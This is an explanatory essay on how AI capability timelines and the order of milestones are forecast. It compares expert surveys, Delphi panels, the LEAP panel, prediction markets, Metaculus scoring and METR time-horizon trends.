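Four rounds of questionnaires allow three revisions, which is enough for a dissenter to adopt the group's order. If every panelist just moves toward the median, the medians never change, and the panel ends with the order it started with but no longer disagrees about it. A Delphi panel can improve an order forecast only when someone's reasons persuade others and the medians shift. The reasons are therefore more useful to a reader than the narrowing range of estimates.

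Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the Delphi method to identify research priorities for AI forecasting. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants wrote free answers to four questions, including which problems researchers in the field should put first and which methods they should use. The organisers merged duplicate answers and sent participants a summary for comment. In the second and final round, 12 participants rated each proposed research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

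The study produced a research agenda. Its top priorities included checking old forecasts, even those that events have only partly settled, and working out how to make forecasts useful to decision-makers. The participants rated statistical methods as more promising than judgment, though they saw value in combining the two. The organisers did not ask when capabilities would arrive or in what order, so the study doesn't forecast either.

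A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts, but about harms rather than capabilities. When asked to pick the three areas of risk that worried them most for 2025–2030, the experts varied widely in their choices. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th out of 24 as a top concern but 20th for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list.

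### From three answers to one date

The 2016 survey that put laundry ahead of the Putnam was the first of four by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It had 352 respondents, and the later surveys had 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the 2024 results. Unlike Delphi panelists, respondents answer once and never see what others said.

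In 2023 the researchers approached people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Each respondent dated four tasks out of 39, so each task received about 250 estimates. Four steps turned those estimates into a date:

1. Half of the respondents received three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the task would be feasible by then.
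2. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three points. This gave every respondent a probability for every year.
3. They averaged those probabilities across respondents, year by year. If three people gave 90%, 20% and 10% for 2033, the average for 2033 was 40%.
4. They reported the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

Averaging the years themselves does not work, because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. When respondents gave the number of years until an even chance that machines could do every job, the median answer was 70 years but the mean was about 784,000, because a few people typed in enormous numbers.

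The fitted curve also distorts the answers somewhat. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points but not usually three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that match every answer exactly, and the pooled results barely changed.

The choice between mean and median has a larger effect. Suppose five people give their probabilities for 2033. For milestone A, all five say 45%. For milestone B, three say 30% and two say 95%. B looks closer by the mean (56% to 45%), but A looks closer by the median (45% to 30%). Real answers can be this lopsided, as when Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% for the automation of every job by 2080 or 2100. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement,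 so there is no settled way to choose between the two orders.

The forecast dates also depend on who answers the survey. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### The order researchers predicted

These are nine of the tasks in the 2023 survey. For each of the first four, the results give only a latest possible date, so their order is unknown.

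| Task | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 |
| Write a song that passes for a popular musician's new release | 2028 |
| Download a language model and train it further, unaided | 2028 |
| Fold laundry | 2033 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 |
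| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 |

These answers still reflect the belief behind the 2016 laundry forecast. Respondents expected a robot to be able to wire a house five years before a machine could prove publishable theorems, even though electricians work in cramped spaces and unfamiliar buildings and need considerable dexterity.

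They also expected AI research to take a long time to automate. The table has a gap of at least 14 years between a system that can fine-tune a model and one that can write a good paper, whereas *AI 2027* puts months between comparable steps. When the researchers asked some respondents to name an existing job that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners got 56. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that ordinary jobs will be automated before research, but it may also reflect a tendency to see one's own work as harder than other people's.

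The 2023 respondents' forecast for human-level AI seems inconsistent with their forecasts for individual tasks. They gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until three years later. Different groups answered the two questions, so possibly no single person held both views.

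The forecast for human-level AI also moved separately from the forecasts for specific tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had based their date for human-level AI on their dates for particular tasks, the two should have moved together. Their answers to the general question more likely reflect a general mood, which makes human-level AI a poor item to place in a sequence with tasks like laundry and house wiring.

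### How wording moves dates and order

Respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

The same gap appears for a single occupation. Adamczewski found that for retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability for 2043 said 50%, but 85% of respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier. A plausible explanation is that respondents who see a list of 10, 20 and 50 years assume a slow timescale before they have thought about the task.

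Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the 2023 medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than 60 years.

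Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who estimated when all jobs would be automated had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

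Asking for probabilities instead of years can change the predicted order of tasks if the effect differs from task to task. If it doubled the predicted time for every task, the order would stay the same. Each version went to half of the respondents, so no task was asked about only in the version that produces later dates. But suppose people who name years put task A at 10 years and task B at 15, while people who give probabilities put A at 20 and B at 18. The two groups disagree about which comes first, and the pooled order depends on how the researchers weight them. In the table above, wiring a house and writing a machine-learning paper are only two years apart, about 17 and 19 years from the survey, so a modest difference of this kind could reverse them.

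The forecasts are a much safer guide to the order of two tasks, or of two occupations, than to the order of a task and an occupation. For example, an occupation with a median forecast of 2070 would be automated well after human-level AI arrives according to the tasks question, but well before it according to the occupations question.

The design also makes it hard to learn what order any individual expects. Each respondent dated only four of the 39 tasks, so of the 250 people who dated a given task, only about 20 would also have dated any other particular task. The order of any two tasks therefore rests mostly on comparing dates given by different people.

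### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that avoids some of these problems by returning to the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month. The panel is called LEAP, but it is unrelated to the theorem prover of the same name. *Introducing LEAP* lists the experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

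Each monthly wave has a theme, such as science, robotics or AI research, and the waves are due to continue through 2028. Most questions are about outcomes that anyone can check later, such as the share of American rideshare trips in self-driving cars. Panellists also give written reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from Wave 8 of a survey of experts and superforecasters, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100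 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A straight line between the two puts the even chance at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, but it shows that a condition in the wording can move a headline date by several years.

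The panel also forecast time horizons. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Together with the AGI forecast, the experts' date implies a gap of about two decades between handling a day's programming task and having general professional ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect a much shorter gap.

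The panel's median expert thought the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On May 8, while panellists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours in under six months, more than three years before the experts' median forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had generally underestimated the pace of progress over the previous 18 months, though by less than superforecasters had.

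Experts on the panel disagree widely. In the early waves, the quarter most optimistic about mathematics gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. For drug discovery, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered medicines to make up half of sales of newly approved drugs in America in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected a tenth.

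Experts' professions explain almost none of the disagreement among their forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* compares the expert groups on each question that bears on the speed of progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Each group contains most of the range of forecasts, so a planner can't resolve the disagreement by trusting economists over engineers.

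Because LEAP surveys the same people each month, researchers could learn more about order from it than from a one-off survey. They could check whether panellists who expect fast progress in mathematics also expect fast progress in robotics. If they do, the disagreement is largely about pace. Otherwise, panellists disagree about the order itself, and the average of their answers may describe a sequence that hardly any of them expects.

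### The dispute over three scenarios

One LEAP question, meant to measure the general speed of progress, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

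The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the best match among three descriptions might still be a poor one, and the institute soon agreed to change the wording. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that panellists had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. This subtler objection took longer to establish.

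Two panellists can give the same answer while expecting very different futures. Suppose one sees a 51% chance of a spectacular, unmistakable advance and a 49% chance of almost no progress. This panellist expects either the whole panel to choose "rapid" or nobody to, and could reasonably answer 51%, the average of those outcomes, or 100%, the single most likely result. Another panellist, certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that the panel will split about evenly, would also answer 51%.

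One of the report's authors defended the format because asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question that no official statistic will settle. That is a real advantage, but the answers still aren't probabilities, and the institute accepted this correction before the end of 2025. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

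The scenarios themselves are a larger problem for forecasting order. Each one sets programming, fiction, science and household robots at roughly matching levels, so choosing one assumes that these abilities advance together. The instructions acknowledged that some abilities might advance faster than others, but told panellists to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. A panellist who expected programming to advance as in the rapid scenario and household robots as in the slow one therefore could not report that view.

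### Asking what depends on what

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes asking experts for the reasons behind an order, which surveys of dates don't collect. Experts identify the milestones on the way to an important capability and draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", an early warning that several other capabilities may be on their way.

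Suppose experts agree that a robot must be able to handle flexible objects before it can wire a house or fold laundry. The map then has arrows from flexible objects to both jobs. It places the skill before each job without giving any dates, and it leaves laundry and wiring unordered, which is reasonable if nobody has a reason to put one first. This order holds only if the skill is strictly required. If handling flexible objects merely makes wiring easier, somebody might find a way to automate wiring first, perhaps by redesigning the cables.

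Events can quickly show that such a map is wrong. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat every human at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do little besides play chess. A survey that asked only for dates might have recorded both milestones as far off, and nobody would have learned that the supposed link between them was false.

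## Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a trader who misjudges the odds loses money. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score every forecast and rank the forecasters, so a careless forecaster loses standing and sometimes a prize. These stakes, which surveys lack, give people a reason to study the question and state what they believe, and encourage people who know nothing about it to stay out.

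Traders and tournament forecasters can respond to news the same day, while researchers usually run surveys a year or more apart. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site with thousands of users, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

### From a price to a probability

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it costs 52 cents. A buyer gains 48 cents if the event happens and loses 52 cents if it doesn't, so a buyer who thinks the probability is p expects a profit of

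0.48p − 0.52(1 − p) = p − 0.52

If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens is trading at 52 cents, anyone who puts the chance of the event above 52% expects to gain by buying, and anyone who puts it lower expects to gain by selling. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, so people read a price of 52 cents as a 52% chance.

A market price gives only an approximate probability because buying and selling prices differ. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered a bet that the company would list at between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. A "yes" cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3 cents, so a pair certain to pay $1 cost 105.6 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. A trader who believed the chance was 64% or 67% could not have expected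 to profit by buying either side at those prices.

### Pooling forecasts without money

Metaculus users enter a probability, or a probability curve if the question asks for a date or a quantity, without betting money. The site scores them once the answer is known. Its scoring rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while saying 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30.

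Metaculus pools forecasts in two ways. Its Community Prediction is a median weighted by when people forecast. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then moves the result towards 0% or 100% to offset what the company regards as systematic human bias. A user who knows far more than everyone else can barely move a median but could place a bigger bet in a market.

### Which comes first?

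Separate contracts on two milestones, like separate medians, only weakly constrain which comes first. Suppose "A by 2030" trades at 60 cents and "B by 2030" at 40 cents. Read as probabilities, these prices imply at least a 20% chance that A arrives by 2030 and B doesn't, in which case A comes first. If both arrive by 2030, or neither does, either could come first. The chance that A comes first could therefore be anything from 20% to 100%.

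The simplest remedy is a contract that pays $1 if A comes before B. A few questions of this kind touch on AI:

| Question | Forecast | Participation | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will GPT-6 come out before the video game GTA VI? | 66 cents | $628,779 traded | May 2026 |
| Will AI solve the next Millennium Prize Problem? | 38% | 230 forecasters | November 2025 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | 0.5% | 92 forecasters | mid-2026 |
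| How long after weak AGI will superintelligence arrive? | 28.1 months | 357 forecasters | mid-2026 |

The GPT-6 contract comes from Polymarket's *GTA VIの前に何が起こりますか?* ("What will happen before GTA VI?"), a group of contracts on which people had bet $21.9 million. The others are on Metaculus, where isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* None of the four compares the milestones that accounts of AI's path disagree about, such as automating AI research and automating ordinary office work.

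Even a direct contract needs careful reading. If neither event happened by July 31, 2026, the Polymarket contracts would pay 50 cents. That is why one contract in the group, on whether Jesus Christ would return before the game came out, traded at 49 cents. Traders were nearly certain that July would pass without either event. The GPT-6 price included the same consolation payment. If p is the chance that GPT-6 came first, and the game was almost sure to miss the deadline, then

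0.66 = p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

so p was about 0.32. Someone who read 66 cents as a 66% chance would have been off by a factor of two.

Metaculus users' separate forecasts also imply that superintelligence will arrive before the first full "general AI system", though no question asked about that order directly. In mid-2026 users expected the first "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, in September 2027. Adding the 28 months they expected between that AI and superintelligence gives about January 2030, ten months before their median date of November 2030 for the full system. This may be partly because the criteria for the full system include robotics, which a superintelligence might not need. Different people also answered each question, and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. A question on which of the two comes first would show whether forecasters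 expect this order.

### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract narrows the range without being a direct bet on order. For example, a bet on "B by 2030, if A arrives by 2030" might cost 50 cents. It pays $1 if both arrive by 2030, pays nothing if only A does, and refunds the 50 cents if A doesn't. Because of the refund, the price measures the chance that B arrives by 2030 given that A does.

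Combined with the earlier prices, this gives:

- both by 2030: 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%
- A only: 60% − 30% = 30%
- B only: 40% − 30% = 10%
- neither: 30%

The probability that A comes first is now between 30% and 90%. Repeating the exercise for each year would narrow the range further, leaving uncertainty only about the order within years in which both arrive.

Metaculus has several questions conditional on AGI. In mid-2026, its users gave a 4.5% chance that mind uploading would have happened by five years after AGI. Their median forecast for annual world economic growth at that point was 7.41%, but only 35 people had made that forecast.

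These prices are useful for forecasting order but are weak evidence for a path, which must also specify causes. In the example, B is more likely if A arrives (50%) than overall (40%). This could be because A helps people build B, or because both depend on the same chips and money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that no wording of a conditional contract can capture the causal claim the contract's writer usually has in mind.

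### Betting on a whole ranking

A market could also cover the full order of many milestones. Ignoring ties, ten milestones can arrive in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. An exchange could list a contract for each order, but if all were equally likely, a fair price for a contract paying $1 would be less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, and two traders would rarely want the same contract.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007), in *Betting on Permutations*, studied a more practical design. Traders bet on some feature of the final ranking, and an auctioneer looks for a set of bets to accept that can't lose money whatever the outcome. Suppose three people each pay 70 cents for a contract worth $1:

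- Ann bets that AI will automate coding before laundry.
- Ben bets that it will automate laundry before drug discovery.
- Cara bets that it will automate drug discovery before coding.

No two of the three bets directly contradict each other, so an ordinary exchange would not match them. But at most two can be right, so the auctioneer can safely accept all three, collecting $2.10 and paying out at most $2.

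How hard it is to find the best set of bets to accept depends on the kinds of bets traders may place. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for bets of the form "A before B", even if the auctioneer can accept part of a bet. This means that no known method stays fast in every case as the list of milestones grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Bets on positions are easier, such as "A will come third, fifth or sixth" or "either A or C will come second". If the auctioneer can accept part of a bet, a computer can find the best set of bets to accept in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It does this by repeatedly finding the ranking that would cost the auctioneer most. For position bets, that means assigning milestones to places, much like assigning workers to jobs, and fast methods for this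 have existed for decades.

It is surprising that "A before B" bets are harder to match than bets on a single milestone's position, because there are far fewer of them. Ten milestones allow only 90 "A before B" bets, while a bet on one milestone's position can name any of about a thousand sets of places. Unfortunately, "A before B" bets are also the most natural way to express a forecast about order.

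An auctioneer can still search quickly for a profitable loop like the one formed by Ann, Ben and Cara, but this search can miss good trades. In one of the paper's examples, every loop taken alone could lose money, yet accepting all nine bets guarantees a profit of 44 cents.

The theorem is not much of an obstacle for a planner with ten milestones, since a computer can check all 3,628,800 orders. Twenty milestones have about 2.4 quintillion orders, too many to check one by one.

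The scarcity of traders is a bigger problem. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) examines a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which a program always offers a price, so nobody has to wait for a partner. A sponsor covers the program's losses, which can't exceed b × ln(N), where N is the number of possible outcomes and b sets how much money it takes to move the price. For a market on the order of ten milestones, the limit is 15.1b. Running 45 separate yes-or-no markets, one for each pair, would risk up to 31.2b, and their prices could contradict one another. Exact pricing is again intractable for long lists, even if traders may bet only that a given milestone will finish in a given place, so the paper proposes an approximation that still limits the sponsor's loss.

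### The Metaculus record on AI

In 2023, after a critic called its AI forecasts close to chance, Metaculus analysed all of its AI questions that had resolved. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The critic's figure of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions.

A score of 0.207 can reflect good forecasting if the questions are hard. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, averages 0.21 on those forecasts. When Metaculus simulated its 64 questions as if every forecast had been perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

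Another 88 questions asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by treating each possible threshold as a yes-or-no question and averaging the Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range. So the forecasts were informative, although many of the questions were about funding, laws and company strategy rather than what AI can do.

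*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines a prize contest commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved clearly, and forecasters had beaten an even spread of probability on about 70% of those. On average, they gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, compared with about 4.5 times across all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, replied that the comparison was a bit unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site.

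Accuracy in the tournament didn't fall over longer time horizons. This is encouraging, but Prieto mostly compared forecasts of under a year with forecasts of about two years. The tournament gives no evidence about forecasts decades ahead, where a good short-range record may not help. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely about AI after months of debate.

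Prieto's most useful result for order is that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, although their forecasts overall were neither too fast nor too slow. Anyone who used their dates to order a benchmark score and a hardware target would therefore have tended to put the hardware too early. Mühlbacher asked whether this might be a statistical accident. Prieto was about 80% confident that the bias on benchmarks was real, but expected forecasters to have learned from it. Prieto also attributed the worst misses on computing power to a temporary rise in chip prices.

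### Long waits, thin trading and loose wording

A trader who bets on a distant event can't use the money in the meantime. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and that savings earn 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so nobody will pay more than 3.4 cents for a "yes" or 64 cents for a "no". Since the two prices add up to about $1, a "yes" can trade anywhere from 3.4 to 36 cents without anyone having a reason to correct it. For a one-year contract with the same 5% chance, the range is only 4.8 to 8.7 cents. An exchange could solve most of this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, and Metaculus avoids it because its users don't stake money.

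Few people trade on long-range AI questions. In May 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) stood at 14 cents, and people had traded $68,600 on it in seven months. They had traded $11.4 million on whether Jesus Christ would return before the release of GTA VI. A trading record from June, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, shows 504 traders and only $9,139 available to trade against. Sports and other short-range events attract far more trading. The exchange Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026).

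Sarma and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in the AI industry could move a thin market to influence public opinion. The usual reply is that others can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but this works only if somebody is watching the market. AI forecasters may soon do that. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged the best AI and human forecasters too close to rank clearly. One AI system produced a forecast in five minutes for $8, and such systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Their skill on unusual, long-range questions is much less certain.

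The wording of market questions causes more trouble than the money involved. The Polymarket contract on AGI pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, but the company could announce it after building only a modest system, or build AGI and not announce it. Sarma and colleagues think concrete criteria generally make market dates too early, because the criteria describe something narrower and easier than the ability people have in mind.

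Resolution criteria can also make forecast dates too late. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024) concerns a Millennium Prize Problem and requires the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Three months later, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The ability arrived long before the forecast date, but journals can take years to check a proof, and people can argue about what counts as "operating independently".

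Questions about whether a person or a machine solved a problem first can lead to disputes over credit. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that mathematicians accused OpenAI that September of trying to upstage them on a very hard problem. isinlor's question on the next Millennium Prize Problem needs a rule for such disputes.

Order forecasts suffer most when the two milestones have different kinds of criteria. If milestone A resolves on a benchmark score and milestone B on products that people use, A has a head start that has little to do with which ability is harder to build. Platforms could ask about each milestone under both kinds of rule and check whether the order stays the same. Traders would still look for loopholes in the wording, but forecasters would know which of their orders depended on the kind of rule.

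### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

If a question won't be resolved for decades, organisers can't reward accuracy soon enough to motivate forecasters. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021, instead rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts.

1. The organisers form two teams of skilled forecasters and keep them apart.
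2. Each member estimates the median answer that the other team will give.
3. The organisers compare the two teams as soon as both have answered, and pay the members who came closest.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast. Suppose the question is whether AI will automate most AI research before most office work. Members can't ask the other team, so their best clue to its answer is the evidence both teams can see. If both teams reason well, each member's best strategy is to work out the right probability and expect the other team to reach it too. The LEAP question on three scenarios also asked people to predict a panel's judgment, but that panel would judge in 2030, after seeing what had happened. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters within weeks, before anyone knows the answer.

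The method discourages people from using knowledge that the other team lacks. A member who works at an AI company might have good private reasons to put the chance at 90%, but expect the other team to say 50%. Under a squared penalty, they would expect to lose 0.16 points by answering 90% and none by answering 50%, so they do better by hiding what they know. Choosing teams with different backgrounds doesn't help, but letting them read each other's arguments before they answer might.

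The method also does not penalise an error that both teams share. If two teams of machine-learning researchers had used it in 2016, both would probably have predicted that AI would master laundry before the Putnam mathematics competition, and both would have earned nearly perfect scores.

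## Extrapolating trends and modelling progress

Surveys and markets collect opinions, and opinions about AI have sometimes changed abruptly. In one year, for example, AI researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier. Several measured quantities have risen much more smoothly. A forecaster who extrapolates one of them assumes that whatever has been driving it, such as more chips or better algorithms, won't stop soon. Sarma and colleagues think this is reasonable for computing power, whose growth follows from the economics of hardware.

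The trend that forecasters lean on most is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it, has four steps:

1. METR writes tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The set it used until May 2026 had 228 of them, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier.
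2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
3. Each AI system attempts each task several times on its own. METR records how often it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
4. METR fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

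The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here a reflects the system's ability, and b sets how much each doubling of task length lowers its odds of success. If b is about 0.69, for example, each doubling halves the odds. A system with a 27-hour horizon then has even odds on a 27-hour task, 2-to-1 odds at 13.5 hours, and 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, at 6.75 hours. It would succeed on 14% of tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours.

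GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons has been steadier than opinion, but it has sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole measurement period and about 131 days since 2023. Early that year a forecasting post, *METR Time Horizons*, reported a doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. It predicted that the fast pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November the pace had not slowed.

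### From 27 hours to a working month

Going from 27 hours to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings (log₂(167/27)). At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months and ends in September 2027. At 7 months per doubling, METR's original estimate, it takes about 18 months and ends in mid-2028.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on a different machine-learning benchmark and finds a similar pace, with a doubling every 4.8 months. However, it estimates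 a horizon of 38 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's estimate of about 12.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons on real work are far shorter than those projected from benchmark scores. He compares the projections with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

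On an exponential trend, an error in the level turns into a fixed delay:

| What changes | Factor | Shift in the date, at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human times off by the typical gap between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 4 months |
| WeirdML tasks in place of METR's | 3.1 | 6 months |
| 80% success in place of 50%, with the slope above | 4 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's in-house work in place of the projection (Naam) | 33 | 18 months |

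Even the last of these delays is only a year and a half, while some forecasters differ by decades. But the table assumes that every version of the horizon grows at the same rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If so, the delay grows every month. Naam's comparison is indirect, because the projected horizons were converted from a different index rather than measured by METR.

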